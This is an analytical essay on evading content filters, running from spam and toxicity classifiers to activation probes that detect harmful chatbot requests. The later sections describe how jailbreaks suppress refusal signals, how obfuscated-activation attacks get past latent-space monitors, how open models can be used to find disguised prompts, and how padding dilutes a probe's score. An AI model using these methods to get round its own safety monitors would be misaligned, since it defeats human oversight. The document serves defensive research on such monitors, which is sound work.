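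A new sender has no sending history, so some providers limit how many messages it can send at first. Word to the Wise, a blog about email delivery, explains that this reduces the number of people who receive spam while the provider works out whether the sender is genuine. Other providers put the mail in the junk folder and watch whether recipients move it to the inbox.

Reputation is of little use if a spammer can forge the name of a reputable sender. SPF addresses this by letting a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the recipient's server can check. Unwanted mail can still pass both checks, because they only verify where a message came from.

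Spammers responded by sending from reputable services. Taylor and colleagues report that spammers used programs to create thousands of free webmail accounts, and had people solve the picture puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups, sometimes for pay and sometimes unwittingly. Mail from these accounts passed authentication and came from a domain with a good reputation. Attackers still use reputable services. In the 2026 test, one phishing message came from a Microsoft 365 business account that had probably been hijacked, and another arrived as a notification from Jira, a widely used system for tracking work requests. Both had valid authentication.

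### The bulk-sender rules of 2024

*New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced three requirements for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail users. Since February 2024, these senders have had to authenticate their mail, let recipients unsubscribe from marketing with one click, and stay below a limit on spam complaints. Yahoo backed the same changes.

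Google tells senders to keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. A bulk sender whose rate exceeds 0.3% can't get Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days. Once a domain qualifies as a bulk sender, it remains one permanently. Google enforced the rules gradually and began refusing more non-compliant mail in November 2025.

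An earlier requirement for some form of authentication had already cut unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 75%. In October 2024, tech360.tv reported that the number had fallen by 65% under the new rules, or 265 billion fewer messages that year. Both figures come from Google and count only unauthenticated messages, so they exclude spam from authenticated senders.

### What a spam campaign earned

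Before 2008, estimates of how often people bought from spam were mostly anecdotal. Jorgensen and colleagues repeated a calculation that a response rate of 0.001% could earn a spammer $25,000 on a $50 product. Kanich and colleagues set out to measure the rate. They ran eight computers infected with Storm, and these computers passed instructions from Storm's operators to the machines that sent the spam. The researchers replaced the web links in those instructions with links to their own copy of the advertised pharmacy. Storm would have sent the spam anyway, and the copied site recorded only who tried to buy, without taking payment details.

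| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The campaign produced about one sale per 12 million messages, less than a hundredth of the rate in the calculation. The 28 orders totaled $2,731.88 over 26 days. Kanich and colleagues estimated they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so the whole network may have brought in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active.

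That is $7.86 in sales for every million messages. The spammer probably kept about half, or $3.93, and the pharmacy programme kept the rest. Hiring someone else to send a million messages reportedly cost a little under $80, so a spammer who paid that price would have lost heavily. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam for themselves. If so, their profit margin might have been thin enough for new defences to threaten it. The researchers called their results a single data point and warned against applying the conversion rates to other campaigns.

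### The banks that took the payments

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites and made more than 100 purchases of medicines, herbal products, imitation luxury goods and software. For 76 of the purchases, they could trace the bank that received the money.

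Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in their study, and one of them, in Azerbaijan, handled more than 60%. A single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a spammer could buy a new domain for under a dollar and rent a new web server for as little as $30 a month. A new account for receiving card payments, however, took days or weeks to set up, and few banks would knowingly accept sellers who advertised through spam. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, many sellers had changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

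Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse card payments to the banks that served spammers. A few undercover purchases would be enough to keep the list of those banks current, and American banks could block a new account faster than a seller could open another. They expected political difficulties, though American card issuers had already stopped some gambling payments in a similar way. The study measured how concentrated the payments were and did not test the proposal.

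### How much of the credit belongs to text classifiers

Identity checks and economics may have done more than better text classifiers to make inboxes usable. The Storm botnet varied the wording of every message to evade text filters, but more than three-quarters of its pharmacy messages never got past the receiving server. Blocklists stopped some of them, but others failed because the addresses were invalid. Sender reputation also removes the main advantage of a good-word attack, because adding words to a message can't improve a spammer's bad record.

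The payment bottleneck, however, can't explain why filters were already working in 2008, because banks were still processing spammers' sales in 2010. In 2008, about 7 in every 100,000 of Storm's pharmacy messages reached the inbox in the Gmail test accounts that Kanich and colleagues set up, compared with about 2 in 100,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. Gmail accepted much of this spam at first, so it was catching it after the initial connection.

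Learned filters also did well before large providers adopted most of these measures, as Cormack and Lynam's tests on mail from 2003 and 2004 showed. Taylor and colleagues call spam filtering a success story for machine learning. In 2015 Google added a neural network to catch spam that could pass for wanted mail, and Kumaran, in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, credits machine learning trained on user feedback. Google has an interest in praising its own technology, but the phishing messages of 2026 support the point. If a message comes from a genuine business account, authentication can't expose it, so a filter has to look at the content, the attachment or the link. The nine products without false positives caught at least 99.5% of the messages that linked to phishing or malware sites. They also had the original sender's address, so their success may not be due entirely to reading the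 content.

The two kinds of defence are also hard to separate. Gmail calculates a sender's reputation partly from how its classifier labels the sender's mail, and the classifier uses that reputation as a feature. None of these studies removed one defence while leaving the others in place. The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that text classifiers worked much better once spammers also had to maintain an identity and pay for each attempt.

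### Why spam needs volume

A filter can make spam unprofitable without catching all of it. A spammer who earned $3.93 per million messages, as in the Storm campaign, and paid $2 to send them would make a profit of $1.93. If a better filter blocked half of the messages that used to get through, income would fall to about $1.96 per million while the cost of sending stayed at $2, and sending more would only add to the loss. A filter that blocked 99% of them would cut income to about 4 cents per million. Spammers with larger margins can make up for lost income by sending more, and Kanich and colleagues note that filtering did push spammers to do so.

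This argument fails when a single success is worth a great deal. A criminal who wants one finance officer's password needs only one phishing message to work, and a person who wants dangerous instructions from a chatbot may need only one useful answer. If each attempt has an independent probability q of getting through, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With a filter that stops 99% of attempts, q is 0.01, and the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A spammer's campaign would fail with only three successes in 300 attempts. These percentages assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts aren't. A filter may block every version of the same request, which lowers the attacker's chances, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts. An operator can also limit the number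 of attempts, n, which is one purpose of the account bans and cross-request monitoring for AI systems covered in a later section.

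## 2017 to 2025: Evading automated moderation on social platforms

Social platforms use classifiers to find abusive comments. This is harder than recognising advertisements because whether a comment is abusive depends on its meaning and tone. The word "idiot" may be an insult, a quotation or a joke between friends, and people often disagree about which comments a platform should remove.

In 2017 Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw released Perspective, a free service that scores how "toxic" a comment is. They defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. They trained the classifier on comments rated by panels of ten people. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Jigsaw is closing the service at the end of 2026.

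### Misspelled insults

Perspective's website let anyone type in a phrase and see its toxicity score. In February 2017, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested nine of the site's sample phrases, such as "It's stupid and wrong", for *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. They misspelled the insulting words or put full stops or spaces between the letters, as spammers had done with "viagra" more than a decade earlier. The original phrases scored between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%.

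A misspelling that worked in one phrase was also likely to work in others, so an attacker could build up a dictionary of them.

Hosseini and colleagues then added "not" to the original phrases. "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%, and all nine negated phrases scored between 65% and 84%. Perspective missed disguised insults and flagged denials of insults, which suggests it relied heavily on particular words.

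Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tried the same misspellings a year later in *All You Need is "Love"*, and eight of the nine phrases scored 53% or more. They concluded that Google had updated Perspective in the meantime.

### Adding the word "love"

Gröndahl and colleagues also rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from four earlier papers. Five used words as features, and two used short sequences of characters. Most were neural networks. The training data came from Wikipedia and Twitter.

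In one attack, they added 10 to 50 words common in the non-hateful training data to each hateful comment. In another, they deleted all the spaces. They then tried adversarial training, which adds altered comments to the training data with their correct labels. The table gives F1 scores for hateful comments. F1 combines the share of hateful comments that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and ranges from 0 to 1 (perfect).

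| Classifier | No attack | Words added | Words added, after adversarial training | Spaces deleted | Spaces deleted, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Simple neural network, characters | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network, words (Twitter set 1) | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
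| Same network (Twitter set 2) | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Same network (Twitter set 3) | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Recurrent network, words (Twitter set 2) | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression, words (Twitter set 1, three classes) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Adding harmless words is the same method as the good-word attack. A neural network can in principle weight a word differently depending on its context, so it can avoid the weakness of a filter that adds up fixed weights. But Gröndahl and colleagues trained different types of classifier on the same data and found that they all did about equally well. They inferred that the neural networks had learned little more than which words and short phrases were typical of each class.

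They also pointed out that adding an insult to a friendly comment can make it abusive, while adding friendly words to an abusive comment may not make it any less so. Jorgensen and colleagues' segment-scoring spam filter relied on the same asymmetry.

The most effective attack deleted the spaces and added the word "love". A word-based classifier treats a comment without spaces as one unknown word, so "love" is the only word it recognises. All five word-based classifiers fell to an F1 of 0.01 or less. The two character-based ones stayed higher, falling from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55, because most of the character sequences inside the words were still there. The same attack lowered Perspective's scores for all nine phrases from at least 0.88 to at most 0.37, and Perspective labelled comments below 0.40 unlikely to be toxic.

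Adversarial training recovered most of the performance the classifiers had lost to added words, though it made one of them worse. It did almost nothing for word-based classifiers when the spaces were missing, because each comment became a new unknown word. For character-based classifiers, removing all spaces before both training and testing was a simpler remedy, and it lowered F1 by at most 0.03. As in Lowd and Meek's spam experiment, the retrained classifiers were tested only on the kind of attack they had trained on.

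The classifiers also produced false positives on swearing. Gröndahl and colleagues tested five on offensive but non-hateful tweets, and four labelled at least 60% of the tweets as hate speech. Adding a swear word to "You are great" raised its Perspective score from 0.03 to 0.82.

### More recent tests

Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) found in *Not-in-Perspective* that Perspective's handling of negation had not improved significantly since 2017. They proposed splitting a comment into segments and reversing the score of any negated insult. Perspective gave "not an idiot" a score of 0.93, which this rule turns into 0.07. The rule handles only negation, and they argued that each type of attack needs its own defence.

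Newer neural networks are also vulnerable. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) report in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* that altered text can reduce the accuracy of leading toxicity classifiers to nearly zero. They traced part of the weakness to individual attention heads, the units that carry out a transformer's attention step in parallel. Switching off one head in a RoBERTa classifier restored up to 70 percentage points of accuracy on attacked text and lowered accuracy on ordinary text by at most 0.6 points. Switching off heads worked at least as well as adversarial training on one collection of comments, but adding training data worked better on another.

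*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2025 test of hate-speech detectors on text written by language models. It confirmed that automated hate campaigns can still evade detectors, although the original test had slightly overstated the problem. OpenAI's newer moderation classifier was slightly more robust than its predecessor. A language model labelled most of the 10,953 texts, and in a sample of 900 its labels matched those of human reviewers 88% of the time.

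Progress on Perspective itself is hard to measure because Jigsaw retrained it without announcing every change, and nobody can now rerun the 2017 tests on the 2017 classifier. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts lost the label "toxic" and 232 gained it, a net fall of 49%.

### A text encoder that tolerates misspellings

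Google had more success by changing how its classifiers represent words. A system that looks words up in a fixed vocabulary has no entry for "st.upid". Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, built an encoder that turns a word's characters into 256 numbers. They trained it on pairs of words so that typos and character-level attacks would have little effect on those numbers. A classifier that uses them can treat a misspelled word much like the correct one. Li and Vorobeychik's grouped features served a similar purpose in spam filtering, but a designer had to specify the groups.

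Google (2023) reported that replacing the Gmail spam classifier's encoder with RETVec improved the spam detection rate by 38% and reduced the false positive rate by 19.4%. The model also used 83% less computation on Google's specialised chips.

Google published no absolute rates. If the 38% is a relative increase in the share of spam caught, the old classifier caught at most about 72% of the spam in the comparison, since a 38% increase from there reaches 100%. The figure may therefore describe one component of Gmail's defences or a difficult subset of spam. RETVec is also trained to handle altered spelling, not correctly spelled innocent words or new code words.

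Large language models may need less help with misspelled text. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* that many of them still performed well when nearly every word was scrambled and people could hardly read the text. They tested general ability, not moderation.

### Algospeak

Social media users also invent substitutes for words that they think will get a post removed or hidden. They write "seggs" for "sex", "unalive" for "kill" and "le dollar bean" for "lesbian". This vocabulary, called algospeak, is most closely associated with TikTok.

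In June and July 2022, researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators who used algospeak. The creators had copied terms from other people's videos or made up their own, often after TikTok had restricted something they posted. Many of their videos were about subjects that TikTok's rules allow, such as sex education. One creator, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said TikTok had removed a video as harassment because it contained the written word "harassment". The interviews can't show how common such mistakes are, because the researchers chose people who already used algospeak and the creators could only guess how the moderation worked.

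Daniel Klug, who co-wrote an early study of algospeak, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok soon recognizes substitute spellings such as "B00BS". People then move to new codes, images or gestures. A popular code word reaches more people but is also easier for the platform to notice.

People also use coded language in harmful posts. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai. At least 11% had coded terms in their titles, captions, on-screen text or speech.

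In Graham's email, a deliberate misspelling was stronger evidence of spam than the correct word, because few honest senders disguised their words. On TikTok, sex educators also disguise words, so a classifier that treats "seggs" as evidence of a violation will block them. Such blocking may affect some groups more than others. In the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), a researcher who studied self-censorship says that people from all backgrounds censor their language, but those most afraid of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups.

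Algospeak differs from an automated attack because an audience has to understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, express the sender's aim as choosing the amount of disguise d that maximises

U(d) × (1 − D(d))

Here U is the share of readers who understand the message and D is the probability that the detector flags it. If everyone understands a plain message but the detector flags 90% of such messages, the product U × (1 − D) is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. A light disguise that lowers U to 0.8 and D to 0.5 raises the product to 0.4. A heavier disguise that lowers U to 0.2 and D to 0.1 reduces it to 0.18.

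Fillies and colleagues disguised 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways at five levels, producing 700 versions. Seven language models judged whether the statements were misinformation and separately tried to recover the original words. About three code words per statement got half of the statements past one of the models, GPT-4o-mini, but it could recover the original from a single code word only 40% of the time. When spellings were altered instead, the model could usually recover the words, and it still flagged over 80% of the statements at the highest level of disguise.

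The language models stood in for human readers, so the experiment doesn't show at what point people would stop understanding. A community that already shares a code word would understand more than an outsider. Someone who disguises a request to a chatbot has a different constraint because the model itself must understand the request, as the next section discusses.

### Dialect and identity

Classifiers can also make more mistakes on some groups' harmless posts than on others'. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence on African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that people had labelled tweets with features of this dialect as toxic more often than other tweets, and that classifiers trained on those labels reproduced the bias. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect "offensive".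 In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial bias in all five classifiers.

Part of the problem comes from the people who label the data. In a 2022 study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

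The mix of training examples also affects scores. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. If the word "gay" occurs in 5% of the abusive comments in a training set and 1% of the harmless ones, a naive Bayes filter gives it a weight of log 5, or +1.6, even when someone is describing himself.

The bias has persisted. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. The services flagged too many replies that opposed hate speech and missed hate expressed in coded language. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used open model, toxic-bert, scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English. Ghimire argues that the greater harm comes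 from the threshold, a seemingly neutral policy that turns the difference in scores into unequal treatment.

An overall false positive rate can hide such a difference. If a classifier wrongly blocks 2% of harmless posts from a tenth of a platform's users and 1% from everyone else, the overall rate is 1.1%. The operator of a refusal trigger would have to measure each group's rate separately to notice the gap.

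### Meta's change of policy in 2025

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would remove fewer posts automatically because its systems were making too many mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes action against large-scale spam.

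Meta kept searching automatically for illegal and severe violations but relied more on user reports for the rest. It switched off some error-prone systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before removing content. In terms of the earlier formula, Meta gave more weight to false positives for less serious offences.

Meta reported that it had halved its moderation mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of what people viewed on Facebook, and violent content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise in bullying and harassment to a spike in March, and the rise in violent content partly to its work on reducing mistakes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that even small increases can be noticeable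 on a platform with billions of posts a day.

Social Media Today objected that a company removing far fewer posts will naturally make fewer mistakes. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down 54% from 7.4 million a year earlier. If the share of wrong removals had stayed the same, mistakes in this category would also have fallen by 54%. Meta had also rewritten its rules on hateful conduct, so part of the drop in removals came from posts it now allowed.

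Civil-liberties groups disagreed about the change. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, said the change matched proposals it had made. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation had caused mistakes but condemned the new rules for allowing more speech against LGBTQ+ people. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* suggested that the announcement was partly political marketing.

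Meta later published its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives over 90% for Facebook and over 87% for Instagram. About one removal in ten was wrong, but these mistakes affected less than 0.1% of all posts because Meta removed less than 1% of posts in total. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports averages of about 91% and 92% for the first half of 2026.

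Precision does not count the harmful posts that stay up. Meta estimates these separately by measuring how often people see content that breaks its rules, but these estimates also depend on the reviewers who label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work.

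## 2023 to 2025: Why reading activations might change the contest, and why it might not

Someone who writes "unalive" on TikTok needs viewers to understand the word and the platform's classifier to miss it. A chatbot user's request has to make sense to the language model, and a probe reads the activations that the same model computes while processing the request. Research since 2023 gives some support both to the view that this makes a working disguise harder to find and to the view that it doesn't.

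### From internal concepts to detectors

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) searched the activations of language models for concepts such as honesty and harmfulness. For harmfulness, they used Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, with 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. They paired the instructions, subtracted one activation vector from the other in each pair, and took the direction along which these differences varied most. For instructions not used to find this direction, position along it predicted harmfulness with over 90% accuracy.

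They then repeated the test with two known jailbreaks. One got past Vicuna's refusal training about half the time and the other in the vast majority of cases, but the detector's accuracy stayed above 90% with both. Zou and colleagues inferred that the model still represented these requests as harmful, and that something else must explain why it answered them. The test covered only one model and two jailbreaks, neither of them designed to fool the detector.

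A year later, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used an even simpler calculation. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and subtracted the average activations:

r = μ − ν

Here μ is the mean activation vector for the harmful instructions and ν is the mean for the harmless ones, at the same layer and token position. If a model had only two activations per token, with means of (4, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones, r would be (3, −1). A probe with r as its weights would give a request with activations (3, 1) a score of 9 − 1 = 8 and one with activations (1, 1) a score of 3 − 1 = 2. The midpoint of the two means scores 6, and a threshold there would block the first request and allow the second. Like naive Bayes, this method sets each weight separately.

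Arditi and colleagues were trying to explain refusals, not build a detector. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, they found a single direction in the activations that controlled whether the model refused. When they strengthened this direction in one of Google's Gemma models, it refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Later studies complicated this finding. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals for lack of ability. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal.

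*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, made a refinement that is more important for a detector by identifying a direction for harmfulness that differs from the one for refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether models treated the instructions as harmful. Some jailbreaks weakened only the refusal signal, so a probe that reads harmfulness could catch a request that the model's training had failed to make it refuse.

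### What a cheap probe could do by 2025

McKenzie and colleagues tested probes as practical detectors of "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. These include requests for medical advice as well as harmful requests, so the results don't directly measure how well a probe would work as a refusal trigger. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on different material, such as medical dialogues and prompts from safety tests. The probes read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model.

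The average AUROC on the test collections was above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sculley and Wachman reported spam error as 1 minus AUROC, so their filter's 0.0093% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.9999. But their filter had an easier task because it kept learning from the same stream of mail.

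The probes did about as well as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion weights. They added roughly a millionth as much computation, because Llama-3.3-70B was already computing the activations.

With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models were good enough to use alone where false positives would affect users directly, and recommended probes as the first stage of a cascade. One such cascade used a probe to classify 60% of the cases and passed the rest to a second model, and it performed as well as the second model alone.

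Probes were also easy to adapt. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its accuracy, and adding more made it more accurate than the best prompted language model. An operator could therefore retrain a probe quickly after a new attack, provided that someone had noticed the attack and labelled some examples.

### No word has a fixed weight

A simple probe adds up weighted activations, but it is not a weighted sum of words. If h(t₁, …, tₙ) is the activation vector that the model computes from a request's tokens, the score is

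s = w·h(t₁, …, tₙ) + b

and adding a word changes it by

w·[h(with the word) − h(without the word)]

In a word-counting spam filter, adding a word changes the score by that word's weight, which is the same in every message. In a language model, the change depends on all the surrounding words, because attention mixes information from different tokens. Adding "museum" to one request might lower its score from 3.0 to 1.8, while adding it to another might lower the score by only 0.1, or raise it.

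Good-word attacks depended on each word having a fixed weight, which let a spammer reuse the same words in message after message. Calculating a linear filter's weights from its scores also depended on those weights being fixed. An attacker who learns a probe's score for a request containing only "prize" can't be sure how the word will affect the score of any other request.

Some words may still have a similar effect on a probe's score in most contexts. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and its classification changed when they deleted "emergency". Harmless text around a high-stakes request could also lower its score.

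An external neural-network classifier also weighs words by context, as a probe does, and added words still fooled several of the hate-speech classifiers that Gröndahl and colleagues tested. The case for reading activations therefore has to rest on the fact that they come from the model that would answer the request, not from a separate classifier.

### The argument from understanding

A spam filter interprets a message separately from the person who receives it, so it may not recognize "V.i.a.g.r.a" even though the recipient does. An external classifier can miss a disguised request in the same way, especially if it is smaller than the chatbot's main model and can't decode something that the main model can. A probe uses the main model's own activations, so it doesn't interpret the request separately.

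One argument for reading activations had no equivalent in spam filtering. To give a useful answer, a model has to work out what the user is asking for, so its activations must carry that information at some point. If harmful requests produce a common pattern, a probe can learn it from plainly worded examples. A disguised request should then produce the same pattern if the model understands it, and won't get a useful answer if the model doesn't.

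In Fillies and colleagues' formula, a light disguise helped senders of algospeak because it reduced detection more than comprehension. Suppose instead that a probe catches 90% of the harmful requests that the model understands, however they are worded. A plain request then succeeds 10% of the time. A disguised request that the model understands only half the time succeeds 5% of the time, so the disguise halves the sender's chances.

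Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* makes a similar case for probes. It says that when Claude processes a suspicious request, its activations can reflect something like "this seems harmful" before it has written an answer, and that these internal representations are much harder to manipulate than the model's final output. Anthropic also found that probes and external classifiers catch different things, which is a reason to use both.

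The most direct test of the argument compares models that can and can't read the same text. *Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on plain text detected encoded harmful text well in models that could read it (AUROC 0.97 to 0.99), but were at or below chance in models that couldn't (0.27 to 0.46). The misses matter little, because a model that can't read a request can't answer it. Spelling and vocabulary are a weaker explanation for the detections, since the wording was equally strange in both cases.

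Evidence also comes from successful jailbreaks. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, examined 554 requests that two Llama models had refused in plain form but answered in altered form. The alterations weakened the refusal signal in some parts of the models, but other parts, in the middle layers, remained strongly active. An untrained detector that read these persistent activations performed competitively with existing detectors.

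*HARC* (2026), by contrast, reports that jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model begins to answer. Both findings could be true of different models, layers or jailbreaks. But if an attack can suppress the harmfulness signal and still get an answer, the model has processed the request correctly without producing the pattern that the probe detects.

### Probes that learned words and phrasing

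The argument from understanding also assumes that the probe has learned a pattern of harmfulness, but it may have learned an easier pattern. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on the activations of seven open models with naive Bayes filters that counted words and short phrases. On familiar kinds of request, the probes were over 98% accurate, while the naive Bayes filters scored between 84% and 100%, with most above 95%.

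That comparison alone proves little, because a crude method can do as well as a good one on an easy test. Wang and colleagues therefore made the test harder in several ways.

| Test of the probes | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests from two collections absent from training | 0% to 43% caught |
| Harmful requests rewritten as harmless ones with the same phrasing | 63% to 92% wrongly flagged |
| Harmless questions with alarming words | 40% to 80% wrongly flagged |

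Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests by replacing the harmful content and keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged most of these harmless versions. When the researchers rephrased them, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, which suggests that the probes had been reacting to the style of the harmful collections. Questions such as how to kill a Python process caused errors because they contain an alarming word, even though they are harmless.

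The training data probably explains much of this failure. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful collection and one collection of ordinary instructions, so a probe could do well by learning how the two collections differed in style. McKenzie and colleagues took more care, having GPT-4o vary the tone, length and language of their examples and removing those that a word-counting classifier could classify from a few telltale words. Their probes performed much better on unfamiliar data, though the "emergency" example shows that they still depended somewhat on single words.

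More recent work has improved probes without settling what they detect. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested probes on 13 collections, each time leaving the test collection out of the training data. After the user's message, they added a short instruction asking the model to classify the message, and they read the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUROC by up to about 4 percentage points. The labels "malicious" and "benign" gave no significant advantage over the meaningless labels "A" and "B", except at strict thresholds. David and Fomin therefore do not claim that their probe detects true harmfulness.

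Misspellings, an old problem for spam filters, also affect probes. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typos sharply change the activations at the misspelled token, and that the change fades over the tokens that follow. Probes that read a single position lost accuracy as a result. Training on misspelled examples still left a loss of 3.7 percentage points. Reading the activations at a later position, after some added text, reduced the loss to 0.6 points. Like RETVec in Gmail, this remedy changes the classifier's input instead of adding every misspelling to its training data.

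### Other directions, copies and stand-ins

A probe may learn a real signal of harm that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) draws this distinction and adds that decoding information from activations doesn't establish that detection will be robust. Suppose that one activation carries the subject of a request and another carries its suspicious tone. A probe that puts all its weight on tone works well when harmful requests sound suspicious but misses those that are worded politely.

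Real models leave far more room for this. With 4,096 activations per token, the activations can change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting a linear probe's score, and the model may not need the one remaining direction to produce a useful answer. Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that attacks could get past a wide range of activation monitors, including supervised probes, while still producing harmful behaviour. These were white-box attacks, so they show what is possible for someone with the model's weights, not how often a chatbot user would succeed.

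Keeping the model secret therefore matters, but the spam research is mixed on how much protection secrecy gives. To an outsider, a model with a probe attached is another filter that takes text and returns a verdict. The query-learning theorems cover some filters with curved boundaries, and Vorobeychik and Li's copying result covers any family of filters that an operator can learn efficiently.

Neither result applies directly to a probe. The query methods require setting activations one by one, which chatbot users can't do. Someone copying the probe with the operator's own learning algorithm would need the activations that the operator's model computes, which a company that keeps its model private doesn't release. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that an attack on a probe will work, though one still might.

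An attacker might instead search for disguised prompts on an open model and send only the most promising ones to the real system. Zou and colleagues noted that the jailbreaks they tried on Vicuna were not specific to that model. A prompt that gets past an open model's refusal training won't necessarily get past a private model's probe, but the open model, like a spammer's copy of a filter, can save queries without being an exact match.

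A probe's position inside the model may also be a weakness. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an early study of probes for Claude models, that probes might be less robust than separate classifiers against direct attacks, partly because they are built into the model under attack. An input that disturbs the model's processing can disturb the probe too, while a separate classifier has different weights and may fail on different inputs. The probes in the study did well against existing jailbreaks, but the researchers had not tested them against adaptive attackers.

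### A short harmful passage in a long conversation

Reading activations doesn't remove the problem of padding, because a probe still has to combine the scores of many tokens. Suppose that a request has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 score +5 and 980 score −1, and that the probe blocks anything with a combined score above 0. The average is

(20 × 5 + 980 × −1) / 1,000 = −0.88

so the request gets through. The same 20 tokens would have triggered the probe if fewer than 100 harmless tokens had surrounded them.

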